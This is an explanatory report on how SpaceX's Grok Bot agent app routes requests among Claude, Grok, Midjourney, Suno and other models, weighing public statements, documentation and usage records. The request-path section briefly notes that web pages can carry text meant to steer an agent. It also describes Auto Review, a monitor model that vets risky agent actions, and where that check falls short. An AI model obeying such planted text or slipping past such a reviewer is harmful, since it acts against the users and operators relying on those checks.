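# How Grok Bot's October 2026 router chooses models and media generators

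## Background: Grok Bot and model routing

Grok Bot is a SpaceX app in which people hand work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as opening websites, editing files and sending messages. SpaceX's AI business, called SpaceXAI at the time and SpaceXSI since the autumn, launched the app as a beta on 11 August 2026. The agents use models from SpaceX and other companies. Grok Bot has a model router, which is software that decides which model handles a request. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said on 7 October that the router would choose from a range of models that included rivals', but SpaceX has not published the rules the router follows.

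### Bots and their computer

Each agent in the app is a Bot, which has a name, a job, its own conversation and its own memory, according to SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots*. The user types a name and then explains the job in a first message. The Bot then stores preferences, standing rules and a dated log of its work. Each Bot's memory is separate, and Bots on the same account share only a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. Most AI products show a list of chats. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains that the designers built the app around Bots instead because people rarely go back to an old chat, and an agent with a lasting job needs to be there the next day. The designers set a practical limit of roughly 50 Bots per account.

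The jobs people give Grok Bot vary widely in difficulty. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, the introduction to the product's documentation, gives examples ranging from booking a dinner reservation to running a marketing campaign. The launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes Bots that the company's own staff used. One copied notes from sales calls into a customer database and drafted follow-up messages. Another reproduced a software bug, filed a ticket and passed the repair to a debugging Bot. Finding a software bug may well require a more capable model than booking a table does, and using that model for the booking would probably waste money.

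All of a user's Bots work on one computer in the cloud, with a browser, a command line and a file system. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* sets out the consequences: if the user signs in to a website for one Bot, every other Bot on the account can use that session, and a file that one Bot saves is open to all of them. Each Bot has its own screen, so several can work in parallel, but the screens are no security boundary. Between users the separation is strict, with dedicated, hardware-isolated machines. (The designers wrote in September that each Bot has its own computer. The later documentation is clear that the computer belongs to the user's account.)

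The work happens in the cloud, so it continues after the user closes the laptop. A user can also give a Bot a routine, a standing task that starts on a schedule or after an event such as an incoming email. A good share of the router's requests may therefore come when nobody is watching the result.

SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* states that a Bot keeps its name, memory and files even though the model underneath can change from one request to the next. A user who has worked with the same Bot for two months may have used several models.

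### SpaceX, SpaceXSI and Cursor

Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023. Its name changed several times in 2026, so sources from different months use different names for the same business. SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceXSI's list of announcements. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that it took the name SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence". Musk's post about outside models came three days later, so coverage of it still uses the name SpaceXAI.

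Cursor began as a code editor with built-in AI, made by Anysphere. In April 2026 SpaceX signed a $10 billion partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the company, and it exercised the option on 16 June, according to the technology site tbreak. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary. Grok Bot had launched three days earlier, so the two companies were still legally separate when they released it together.

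On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, notes that Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary and that Cursor's team is now part of SpaceXSI. The editor kept its agent harness, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. SpaceX had already been using the name Grok Build since May for a coding agent that runs in a terminal. In the product family described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), Grok is the general chat assistant, Grok Build is for programming, Grok Bot is for knowledge work, and two other products serve developers and coding agents.

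Much of Grok Bot runs on Cursor's systems. Users sign in with a Cursor account and can't delete their Grok Bot account without also deleting their Cursor account. The Bots' computers run in Cursor's cloud, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot*. When a user connects an app such as Gmail, Cursor's servers hold the login token, and the Bot uses the app without receiving the token.

None of the companies has explained why, but the most likely reason is that Cursor's staff built the product. Shortly before the merger closed, The Information's *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Cursor was preparing a general-purpose agent, code-named "Sand", that might be released as Grok Bot. Cursor's statement on the acquisition also supports this explanation. It says the company went from completing lines of code to "building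 AI teammates that you can give real work to", which is almost the same wording SpaceXAI had used to introduce Grok Bot that week. SpaceXAI called the product an internal prototype that had spread through the company, but did not say whose prototype it was.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supplies a model to Grok Bot. Since May, it has also had an agreement with SpaceX's AI business for access to Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's computing centers.

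### Tokens, turns and caching

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and their makers charge by the token. Output tokens, which the model writes, usually cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Most makers sell several models, ranging from small and cheap to large and expensive. A model tier is a class of models with similar capability and price.

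The number of messages a user sends to an agent is a poor guide to the number of tokens the agent uses. A turn is one user message together with all the work the agent does in response. TanStack's *Grok Build*, a guide for programmers embedding the Grok Build coding agent in their own software, describes a single call as running one full turn, during which the agent runs its own loop and tools. A ten-word message can set off dozens of calls to a model. SpaceXSI therefore meters Grok Bot's free trial by agent steps and tokens, and warns that one big task can use up the whole trial.

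At each step, the software normally sends the model everything relevant so far: the instructions, the conversation, and the web pages and files the agent has opened. Most of that text is the same as in the previous step. With prompt caching, the provider can reuse text the model has already processed and charge less for it. If the stored copy is missing, which is called a cache miss, the customer pays the full price again.

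Suppose a small model costs $1 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. An agent completes a turn in ten steps, each with 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. (In practice, the input would grow from step to step.) Without caching, the turn uses a million input tokens and costs $1.02. With caching, the input costs 10 cents for the first step and 2 cents for each of the other nine, so the whole turn costs 30 cents, only 2 cents of which is for output.

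If a router switches to a different model with identical prices halfway through, the new model has no stored copy of the text. It therefore processes all 100,000 tokens at the full rate, and the turn costs 38 cents. The switch alone adds about a quarter to the bill. This gives a router for an agent a reason to stay with its current model that a router for single questions doesn't have.

### Four ways to route

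People use the word "routing" for four rather different decisions, and a product can make any combination of them.

Routing by difficulty means choosing between a small model and a large one to save money, since a small model can handle many requests equally well. But the router has to estimate the difficulty before the work is done, and a request like "Fix the failing test" might take a one-character change or an afternoon of work.

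Routing by kind of work means choosing among large models, more for quality than for savings. Two models may cost about the same, while one is better at code and the other at drafting a contract. SpaceXSI's stated standard for Grok Bot, the model "most likely to deliver the best outcome", sounds most like this approach. Routing this way requires knowing which model is best at what, and that knowledge quickly becomes outdated. SpaceX alone released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between mid-July and late September 2026, and each release could change which model is best for a given kind of work.

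A router can also choose a model by medium. Of the outside suppliers Musk named, Anthropic makes models for text, Midjourney for images and Suno for music (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克：Grok Bot不再只认自家模型，择优选用Claude等最佳AI* (2026), read the announcement as a move from mainly in-house models to a mix that depends on the task, across text, image and audio. Even when the medium is obvious, as in a request for a song, it only narrows the choice. SpaceX has its own image generator, Imagine Image 2.0, released in August, so a request for a picture still leaves a choice between that and Midjourney. One job can also need several media. A Bot running a campaign may have to write the text, make the poster and find some music, and the need for the poster may only become clear halfway through the turn.

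Routing by availability means sending a request to a replacement when the first choice fails, for example because a model's servers are down or overloaded. It is a standard feature of services that resell many companies' models. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, mentions "fallbacks" alongside "smart routing" in its description of one such service, OpenRouter. SpaceX had a recent reason to consider this kind of routing, since users reported trouble reaching Grok on the web and on phones on 6 October, the day before Musk's post. Nothing public connects those reports to the change in Grok Bot.

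A supplier can also withdraw its models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to Ehsan, OpenAI later reportedly extended access with no end date, though SpaceX has not confirmed this. The contract concerns Cursor and its bearing on Grok Bot is unclear, but a product that depends on competitors' models needs a plan for losing access to one of them.

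Musk's three examples are consistent with a router that chooses by kind of work and by medium. They don't show whether Grok Bot also sends easy tasks to small models or what it does when Claude is unavailable.

### Two ways to be wrong

A router that chooses between tiers can err by sending an easy task to an expensive model, which completes it but wastes money, or by sending a hard task to a cheap model, which fails.

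The turn described earlier cost 30 cents on the small model. If a large model charges five times as much for everything, the same turn costs $1.50. Using the large model for a task the small one could have done therefore wastes $1.20, while using the small model for a task it can't do wastes 30 cents, provided that someone notices the failure and reruns the task on the large model. If the small model fails with probability *p*, trying it first costs 0.30 + 1.50*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $1.50 for going straight to the large model whenever *p* is below 0.8.

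Hardly anyone would want to run an agent that way, because the calculation leaves out the user's time and is right only if someone notices every failure. A chatbot's user can see a bad answer on the screen, but a Bot that misreads a sales call may put wrong entries in the customer database and draft follow-ups based on them. If the job was a routine that ran at six in the morning, a customer may be the first to notice. SpaceXSI says the Bot can stop for the user's approval before sensitive or consequential actions. This helps with sending messages and making payments, but it helps less with work that looks finished and is subtly wrong.

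Errors also occur in the other kinds of routing, but they are harder to see on a bill. If a router picks the weaker of two equally expensive models for a piece of legal drafting, the user gets a worse draft at the same cost. A fallback can also lower quality by answering the request with a model that wasn't the first choice for the job.

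## What SpaceX disclosed in October 2026

SpaceX announced the change in posts on X. Musk wrote two of them, and members of the Grok Bot team added details in their own. A Cursor help article reportedly describes the same arrangement. Neither of Musk's posts said that each kind of task had its own supplier, although several news outlets described the arrangement that way.

### Musk's two posts

Musk posted the announcement at 06:46 UTC on 7 October, which was 11:46 pm on 6 October in California. This time comes from the post's number, in which X encodes the time of posting. The two dates that outlets reported are therefore both correct. 송 (2026), in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, noticed that the site Teslanorth gave 11:46 pm on 6 October while tbreak gave 7 October.

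Constantin quotes Musk as writing, "Going forward, @SpaceX will use the best back end model for any given task", meaning the model that does the work behind the app, out of the user's sight. Musk included "Claude Opus 5.5, MidJourney, Suno and other leading APIs" among these models. APIs are interfaces that let one company's software use another company's service, usually for a fee. Musk's standard for choosing was "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome."

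The post contains a standard and three examples. Constantin noted that Musk did not say which tasks would go to which outside model. Musk also left the list open, since "other leading APIs" could cover almost any supplier, and he didn't mention SpaceX's own models. Grok 4.7 would presumably still get the tasks it does best, but the news site Daily Beirut, which 송 cites, noted that Musk had not confirmed it was an option.

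Musk posted a follow-up within twelve hours. Miranda (2026), in *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*, published its text in Spanish on the technology site Hipertextual at 18:40 UTC on 7 October. Miranda merged the two posts into a single quotation, with the follow-up in the middle of the original announcement. Translated back into English, Musk's follow-up said that Grok Bot will use whatever gets users the best result, sending simple questions to small, fast models and questions with complex answers to large models. He did not name a supplier in the follow-up.

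The follow-up adds routing by difficulty to an announcement that had seemed to be about routing by kind of work and media. Products usually route by difficulty to save money, but Musk described the small models as fast and didn't mention their price. On his account, a small model can give a better outcome for a simple question because it answers sooner, so the two posts are compatible. Saving money was probably also a motive.

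In Miranda's version, the rule depends on how complex the answer is, so a short, plain question such as "Should we renew this contract?" could still go to a large model. It's risky to rely heavily on a translation's wording, though, and Daily Beirut's version refers simply to complex questions.

### What the Grok Bot team added

On the same day, Lauren (@poteto), a member of the Grok Bot team, made a much more specific claim. According to 송, she wrote that Opus 5.5 powers all Bots and that a Bot can start Cloud Agents on any model Cursor has. 송 took this to mean that Claude had become the standard model for every Bot, rather than one used only for occasional specialized jobs.

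*Grok Bot 免费开放 Opus 5.5 直连，马斯克用"算力补贴"砸开第三方模型付费墙*, a Chinese article that the financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished from the AI outlet 新智元, gives a slightly different account of the same statement. It reports that Lauren confirmed the Bots would run directly on Opus 5.5 and that the team had begun releasing the change in batches. The two accounts are consistent if the team had decided to move every Bot but had moved only some of them. In that case, two users with the same subscription could have had different models on 8 October.

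Lauren's remark about Cloud Agents concerns a separate choice of model. A Cloud Agent is a Cursor coding agent that a Bot can start to write or repair software. A reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a thread on Cursor's forum from before the announcement, explains that these agents run in the user's own Cursor account and count against the Cursor plan, while conversations with the Bot count against a separate Grok Bot allowance. If the Bot starts an agent without naming a model, the agent uses the default in the user's Cloud Agent settings. The user can also tell the Bot which model the agent should use. In the cases the reply describes, a person has chosen the model, so the variety of models available to Cloud Agents is not evidence of automatic routing.

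According to 华尔街见闻, a product lead, akshaya, wrote that the team had used Opus 5.5 internally for some time, with amazing results. During a call with a customer, she mentioned a feature request to her Bot, which wrote a full product requirements document within seconds. A Cloud Agent then began building the feature, which led to a code change that was ready to merge.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September, so the internal trial can't have lasted more than a few weeks. The story also describes a single success, told by someone responsible for the product. Readers can't tell from it how often such a chain of work fails, or whether Grok 4.7 would have managed the same job. That comparison would be interesting because SpaceX had trained Grok 4.7 to understand Grok Bot's harness, according to tbreak's report as 송 relays it. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September, so if Lauren's claim is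 accurate, the company was replacing a model it had prepared for this product with a competitor's only weeks later.

### The help article and the changelog

Cursor also has a help article about the models behind Grok Bot. The fullest account of it is an audit, The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), which reports that the article is undated and describes routing that includes Claude as the way Grok Bot already works. One language model wrote the audit and another judged it, so it deserves some caution.

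The audit appeared on 10 October, so Cursor must have published its help article by then. If the audit describes the article correctly, Cursor was presenting the routing as current practice within about three days of Musk's post. On 8 October, 송 had written that the posts by Musk and the staff were the only public basis for the story and that no official product page existed. Either Cursor published the article between 8 and 10 October, or 송 overlooked it.

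SpaceXSI's documentation is consistent with the help article. According to its FAQ, mentioned in the background section, the model under a Bot can change from one request to the next. The FAQ doesn't identify the models or show how often the model changes.

The Stochastic Parrot reported that, as of 10 October, the product's public changelog had no entry for the routing, and that its newest entry, for version 0.68.1, didn't contain the words "Claude", "Opus", "Anthropic" or even "model". The changelog does cover small changes, such as a search of Gmail's spam folder and a larger screen for the Bots' computers (up from 1280×800 pixels to 1920×1200), so it would be odd for it to leave out a new main model.

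The missing entry is weak evidence that the switch was still incomplete on 10 October. SpaceX can switch models on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, which may explain the omission, but not fully, because the larger screens presumably didn't need a new version either.

### The usual summary, clause by clause

Musk is the source for only half of a common summary of the announcement, which is that Grok Bot sends quick questions to small models, hard problems to large ones, images to Midjourney and audio to Suno. He described that half as something Grok Bot would do.

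The clauses about small and large models come from the follow-up of 7 October. Musk referred to simple questions, which are a little different from quick ones, since a question that is quick to ask can take a lot of work to answer. Miranda's text of the follow-up uses only the future tense, and no staff member is on record as saying that small models had begun answering questions.

Musk named Midjourney in his first post but didn't say it would handle images. It probably does, since Midjourney is known for making images, and Miranda wrote that it would be used to generate them. It's much less certain that all images go there, because SpaceX also has its own generator, Imagine. 华尔街见闻 reported that Midjourney was available and described Grok Bot's built-in image generation as quite good, but Musk gave no rule for choosing between the two.

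Suno makes music, so "audio" is too broad a word for its role. Miranda also included sound effects, which Musk had not mentioned. Teslanorth lists voice calls among Grok Bot's recent features, but none of the reports connects Suno with speech. The case for sending music to Suno is still stronger than the case for sending images to Midjourney, since SpaceX's AI business had no music model of its own, according to tbreak.

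Some outlets also mentioned Claude. Miranda suggested, as an example, that Grok Bot could rely on it for reasoning and programming. Android Headlines stated outright that Claude handles heavy reasoning and coding, but The Stochastic Parrot found no document that supported this. 华尔街见闻 described a system that switches to Opus 5.5 for very difficult code and complicated long texts. This is hard to reconcile with Lauren's claim in the same article that every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, since the system would then have no other model to switch from.

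### "Will use" or "now uses"

Two of the earliest reports, published four minutes apart, described the timing of the change differently. Hall's (2026) headline, *Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude*, put the improvement in the past. Constantin wrote that Grok Bot "will use" the outside models, although the article's search-engine summary has "will now use". The next day IT之家 took the post to mean that Grok Bot could call on stronger outside models in future. 华尔街见闻 reported that all three were already integrated and ready to use.

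Musk's phrase "Going forward, we will" could describe a policy that starts that day or one that starts next quarter. Miranda translated the opening as "from now on", which is a fair rendering and favors an immediate start, but Musk gave no date, as tbreak noted.

For Claude, other evidence points to a start around the time of the post. Lauren's statement came the same day, and one version of it mentions a rollout already under way. akshaya's team had been using the model before that. If The Stochastic Parrot's account is right, Cursor's help article described the arrangement as current by 10 October. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but the statements agree and come from people who worked on the product. Claude was very probably answering requests for some customers by 10 October, but it is unknown whether it was doing so for all of them.

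新智元 tried to check which model it had reached by turning off its web search and asking who "Tibo" was, reasoning that only a very recent model could answer. The model answered correctly, and 新智元 concluded that it was the newest one. The test shows at most that the model was trained on recent text. Grok 4.7 was also only weeks old, and the article doesn't report asking it the same question.

The evidence for Midjourney and Suno is much weaker. 华尔街见闻 states that the Bots could already call on them, but its worked examples all feature Opus 5.5: a Bot that sorts replies on X, a team of Bots for financial research, and a 30-second advertisement. The staff statements in these reports don't mention either company. The evidence supports only the wording "will use" for both.

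Later statements give no start date either, though two are relevant. On SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October, Musk told analysts that Grok Bot "may end up being what uses most of our Super Intelligence compute" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). SpaceX uses some of its computing power for its own AI products and rents some to other companies, including Anthropic, which uses Colossus 1. Requests to Claude would normally run on Anthropic's share or on computers elsewhere. If Musk expected Grok Bot to use most of SpaceX's own share, he probably expected SpaceX's models to do a large part of the work. But this was a forecast, and he may have been thinking of a time when Grok models would be good enough to replace Claude.

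The other statement concerns cost. After a user complained that a Grok Bot allowance had run out four days early, Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving the product "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reported that Musk had deliberately tightened the limits. 华尔街见闻 reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and quotes a commenter who says it is far more expensive to serve than Grok's own models. Claude may have caused the problem, but these reports don't establish that it did.

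But other explanations work just as well. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said on the earnings call that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice the September number. SpaceX doesn't sell Grok Bot separately. It includes the product in SuperGrok, its subscription for the Grok assistant, and in most paid Cursor plans, so an existing subscriber who starts using Grok Bot adds costs and may add no revenue. Musk also said that people were using it more each week. Osmonbekov attributes the pressure to agents that take many steps per task. Neither article identifies the models that raised costs.

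### Opus for every Bot, small models for simple questions

Lauren's claim and Musk's follow-up appeared on the same day, but they can't both have been literally true of the product at that moment. If Opus 5.5, which is not a small model, powers every Bot, then Bots can't also be sending simple questions to small models.

The two statements may describe different times. Lauren was telling users about a change that her team was then releasing, while Musk was describing how the product would choose in future. Their tenses fit this reading. It is also plausible in practice, because moving every Bot to one strong model is much simpler than building a router that can estimate difficulty, and a team could reasonably do the simpler job first.

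It's also possible that Opus 5.5 runs each Bot and hands parts of the work to other models. 华尔街见闻 describes such a division, in which the main Bot coordinates and Cloud Agents carry out the pieces. This arrangement would suit Midjourney and Suno, because a language model needs another program to make a poster or a song. It fits less well with Musk's statement that simple questions would go to small models, because Opus 5.5 would have to read each question first, losing most of the time saved by using a small model.

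Lauren may instead have meant that Opus 5.5 was the default and left out the exceptions, which is common in a short post. The difference in timing seems the most likely explanation, because it would make both statements true. In that case, Grok Bot had a new main model in early October, and Musk's announcement described a router that was still planned. According to the documentation, the model can change between requests, which suggests that SpaceX later carried out at least part of the plan. A record of which model served each request would answer the question, and SpaceX's security page reportedly offers administrators one.

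### What SpaceX left out

Musk's rule depends on a classifier, a component that can tell a simple question from a complex one. The classifier could be a small language model, a list of rules or the Bot's main model, but SpaceX hasn't said which of these it uses, if any. It also hasn't published the threshold at which a request counts as difficult enough for a large model, so nobody outside SpaceX can tell how the router balances quality against cost.

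SpaceX has also released no test results. The phrase "best outcome" implies that someone has compared the models on the kinds of work Bots do, but the closest thing to a result its staff are known to have published is akshaya's story about the customer call.

The terms with suppliers are also unknown, including what SpaceX pays for each request to Claude and what Anthropic, Midjourney and Suno may do with the text and files they receive. Musk's announcement drew 35.9 million views and more than 4,500 replies, according to a Teslanorth count cited by 송. Some users asked in their replies how Grok Bot would protect private conversations that went to outside companies, and some wanted a way to opt out, but Musk gave no particular explanation.

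The table sorts the claims by type of support. "Stated" means Musk or a staff member said it, "documented" means it appears in the companies' help pages or forum replies, and "reported" means it is based on an outlet's interpretation.

| Claim or detail | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX will use the best model for each task, including Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno | Stated, as a plan | Musk's first post, in Constantin |
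| Simple questions will go to small, fast models and those with complex answers to large ones | Stated, as a plan | Musk's follow-up, in Miranda |
| Opus 5.5 powers all Bots | Stated, as current or in staged release | Lauren, in 송 and 华尔街见闻 |
| Staff used Opus 5.5 before the announcement | Stated | akshaya, in 华尔街见闻 |
| The model can change from one request to the next | Documented | SpaceXSI's frequently asked questions |
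| Routing that includes Claude is current practice | Documented, without a date | Cursor's help article, as described by The Stochastic Parrot |
| Cloud Agents use the user's default model unless the Bot names another | Documented | Reply on Cursor's forum |
| Images go to Midjourney and music to Suno | Reported | Inference from what the two companies make |
| Claude handles reasoning and code | Reported | Inference by several outlets |
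| Date on which each outside model came into use | Not disclosed | None |
| Role of Grok 4.7 after the change | Not disclosed | None |
| Classifier that separates simple from complex requests | Not disclosed | None |
| Thresholds for choosing a large model | Not disclosed | None |
| Test results behind "best outcome" | Not disclosed | None |
| Prices and data terms agreed with suppliers | Not disclosed | None |

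## How a request moves through Grok Bot

Cursor's servers choose the model that runs Bot. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, last updated on 23 November 2026, diagrams a request's path between the app, those servers, the model providers, the user's cloud computer and any connected apps. The diagram shows the router only as a label, "Cursor selects the model", but SpaceXSI describes the rest of the path in enough detail to follow a request from start to finish.

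### From the app to the model and back

Suppose a user asks a Bot to send the new price list to every customer who requested it last week. The desktop or phone app passes the message to Cursor's servers, which apply any rules the user's employer has set. The servers pick a model and send the prompt to the model's provider.

A language model can't search a mailbox by itself. It replies with a tool request, in this case for a Gmail search, and Cursor's servers run the search through the connected app. The model receives only the emails found. If the price list is on a website without a connector, the Bot opens the site in the browser on its cloud computer. SpaceXSI recommends using the connector wherever one exists because it is more reliable than clicking through pages.

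The results go into the next prompt. The servers mark web pages and other outside material as untrusted, since a page can contain text written to steer an agent. The model then calls another tool, and this repeats until the emails are ready. Even this small job probably takes half a dozen calls to a model.

The router could switch models at each of those calls, and it's unclear whether it does. SpaceXSI says the model can change from one request to the next, but "request" is ambiguous. If it means the user's message, one model handles the whole turn. If it means a single call, one model might search the mailbox and another write the emails.

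The security page uses "model request" in the second sense, when it describes a feature that lets a company's own server inspect each model request before the model runs, including the web pages and app results gathered so far. But the statement about changing models is in an FAQ for ordinary users, who would take "request" to mean something they asked for. The cost of cache misses, calculated in the background section, is also a reason to keep one model for a whole turn.

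### The model that checks risky actions

Some actions, such as emailing a customer, cannot be undone, so a separate model called Auto Review examines risky actions before the Bot carries them out. It can let an action proceed, ask the user for approval or block it. It covers commands typed on the cloud computer, calls to connected apps, clicks on the screen, changes to routines and the launch of other agents.

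In the price-list example, the user would normally see the emails before they are sent, because Bots prepare outgoing messages as drafts unless the user turns drafts off, according to SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate*. With drafts off, Auto Review is the main check left. When a routine needs approval, the request expires after about 30 minutes, so a request made at six in the morning may expire before the routine's owner wakes up.

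SpaceXSI calls the reviewer independent but hasn't named the model behind it. It could be a small model trained for this job or a second copy of the model running the Bot. A copy would be more likely to repeat the original's mistakes.

Auto Review checks whether a Bot's actions match what the user asked for, not whether the router chose well. If a weak model writes a clumsy email to the right customers, Auto Review probably won't stop it.

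### Two places to choose a model

Cursor's servers choose the model for a Bot's own conversation, and the user has no setting to change it. Opus 5.5 is the only model named in the FAQ, in a sentence about how "routing a task to Opus 5.5" affects the user's costs. The wording suggests that some tasks were going to other models by mid-November, though in early October a member of the Grok Bot team had said that Opus 5.5 powered every Bot.

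According to *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, the second choice comes when a Bot starts a Cloud Agent, and the user can influence it through the default setting or an instruction to the Bot. For example, if a user whose default is Grok 4.7 asks a Bot to repair a checkout page, Opus 5.5 might read the request and write the instructions, and Grok 4.7 would then write the code, though the user would see only one Bot doing the job.

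The models available for the second choice depend on the user's plan. Cursor limits its Free and Plus plans to its first-party models, which are three versions of Grok and a fast coding model called Composer. Premium and higher plans add outside models at the suppliers' list prices. Linking a SuperGrok subscription to a free Cursor account adds Grok Bot usage without changing the Cursor plan, so the Bot may run on Claude while any Cloud Agent it starts is presumably limited to Grok and Composer.

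Cursor also publishes short advice for people choosing a model by hand. It recommends Grok 4.7, its flagship, for the hardest and longest tasks, Composer for quick interactive coding, and Claude Opus or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for complex, multi-step work. There is no evidence that Grok Bot's router follows this advice.

A user can set Cursor to Auto to have Cursor Router, a separate product with a published method, choose the model. One request can then pass through two routers, the first choosing a model for the Bot and the second choosing one for its Cloud Agent.

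A request involves at least two choices. Someone at SpaceXSI also had to choose the model for Auto Review. A Bot can start subagents too, which are helpers that work on part of its task, and it isn't clear what determines their models. It's also unclear whether a Bot ever specifies a model for a Cloud Agent without being told to. If it does, the language model running the Bot is acting as a router.

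### Claude and Grok in the August usage records

Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that SpaceX didn't appear to have disclosed Grok Bot's models at the August launch. That month, RuntimeWire found a hidden model picker in the product with 33 entries. The picker shows that the software could call many models, but it's weak evidence about which ones answered requests. Grok Bot runs on Cursor's systems, so the list may have come from Cursor. Cursor's labels can also include speed and effort settings, so the 33 entries could represent far fewer separate models.

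The usage records are better evidence. In the Cursor forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, one customer reported many requests to Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 while a Bot was working, and said the charges stopped when the Bot stopped. A second customer counted 52 million Claude Opus tokens, along with some Grok usage, after using 38% of a weekly allowance. Unless Grok was down often, that is too much usage for Claude to have been only a backup for Grok outages.

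A screenshot further down the thread carries the date 1 September, so the first posts probably date from late August.

A Cursor employee replied that Grok Bot picks these models on the server, which is why they appeared in the records of people who had never selected them. So Claude was already part of Grok Bot more than a month before Musk's announcement, even though Constantin reported in October that the product would "no longer run only on SpaceX's own AI models". The new parts were Opus 5.5, the public commitment to use outside models, and perhaps a larger share of the work for Claude.

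The employee first said that the charges began only after the customer's weekly Grok Bot allowance ran out, but later accepted that they had begun earlier and suggested ordinary Cursor usage, such as Cloud Agents, as a possible cause. The customer replied that no Cloud Agents had been running, and that 99% of their own Cursor work used Grok 4.6 at a higher effort setting than the one in the records. A Cloud Agent's model depends on the user's settings, so one running on this customer's default model wouldn't have produced the Claude entries.

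It's harder to tell why the usage alternated between the two models. A router may have been judging each piece of work to choose a model. Or the Bot may always have used one model for its main conversation and another for its subagents, which was roughly the customer's guess. The customer had also started several long tasks for the weekend, and different tasks may have used different models. Only the first explanation involves a router of the kind Musk later described.

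The first customer's Claude entries ended in "thinking-low", which appears to mean that the model was set to do little reasoning before it answered. Another customer saw entries for Opus 5 at a high setting and thought they had appeared after a request for help with a coding project. Adjusting the reasoning effort of one large model is another way to spend less on easy work without handing it to a weaker model. Grok Bot may have been doing this in August, but the evidence is one person's recollection, and a coding request could have started a Cloud Agent.

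### Choosing a generator by medium

Choosing a music model for a song request is simpler than judging how difficult a question is. Users usually name the medium they want, which rules out models that can't produce it, but they seldom say how difficult a request is. They will also notice at once if they receive a picture instead of a song, but may not notice that a plausible analysis is wrong.

Grok Bot may not need a separate router for media requests. The language model running the Bot already has to understand the request, and it can call an image tool the same way it calls a Gmail search. SpaceXSI's *Use Grok Bot* says that a Bot creates pictures and short video clips only when the user asks for them, which makes the decision easier. Under that rule, a Bot running a campaign shouldn't make a poster unless the user asks for one. The Bot can work from a description or from images the user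 has shared, and it keeps the results in its Library.

Choosing between Midjourney and SpaceX's Imagine is much harder, because which of two posters is better depends partly on taste. A program can't test a poster the way it can test code by running it. SpaceX would need people's ratings, or records of which pictures users kept, to know which generator gives the "best outcome", and it has published neither.

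SpaceXSI does publish one small rule of this kind, for developers who use its image model directly. According to its *Release Notes*, since 28 August the model has had an automatic quality setting, which uses low quality for new images and medium quality for edits, regardless of how demanding the picture is. Developers can therefore predict what the setting will do, which nobody can yet do with Grok Bot's choice between Imagine and Midjourney. It is not known whether Grok Bot uses the same setting when it calls Imagine.

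### Midjourney and Suno as destinations

To use Midjourney or Suno automatically, Grok Bot needs an API from that company, either public or privately arranged. Musk's phrase "other leading APIs" implies that SpaceX has access to both, but coverage of the announcement includes no confirmation from either company. It also doesn't establish whether either one sells a public API that Grok Bot could use.

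A Bot could also reach the two services without any such arrangement. Users can add their own connectors, and a Bot can operate websites that have no connector. Someone with a Midjourney subscription could therefore probably sign in on the cloud computer and have a Bot make pictures there, although the site may block automated use. The user would then be choosing the generator and paying for it, so a Midjourney picture in a Grok Bot conversation does not by itself show that the router works as Musk described.

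SpaceX's own generator, Imagine, is the most likely choice for video. Musk did not name a video specialist, and SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities* lists a wide range of video functions for developers using Imagine, including generating clips of up to 15 seconds, editing them from a written instruction, continuing a clip from its last frame, and following up to 14 reference images. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that independent benchmarks put an earlier version, Grok Imagine 1.0, level with or ahead of leading models on quality, at a lower cost than premium competitors. SpaceX therefore has less reason to look outside for video than for music.

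Imagine's clips can also include dialogue, sound effects and music, so music doesn't always have to come from Suno. Imagine might generate a few bars of music along with a ten-second clip, but a complete song, or a track that runs under several clips, is more clearly a job for Suno.

### Speech is a separate job

Most of the sound in Grok Bot is speech, which doesn't require a music generator. A user can dictate a message, play a voice memo from a Bot or hold a live conversation with one. In the United States, a Bot can also phone a business to book a table, while the user follows a live transcript and can take over the call.

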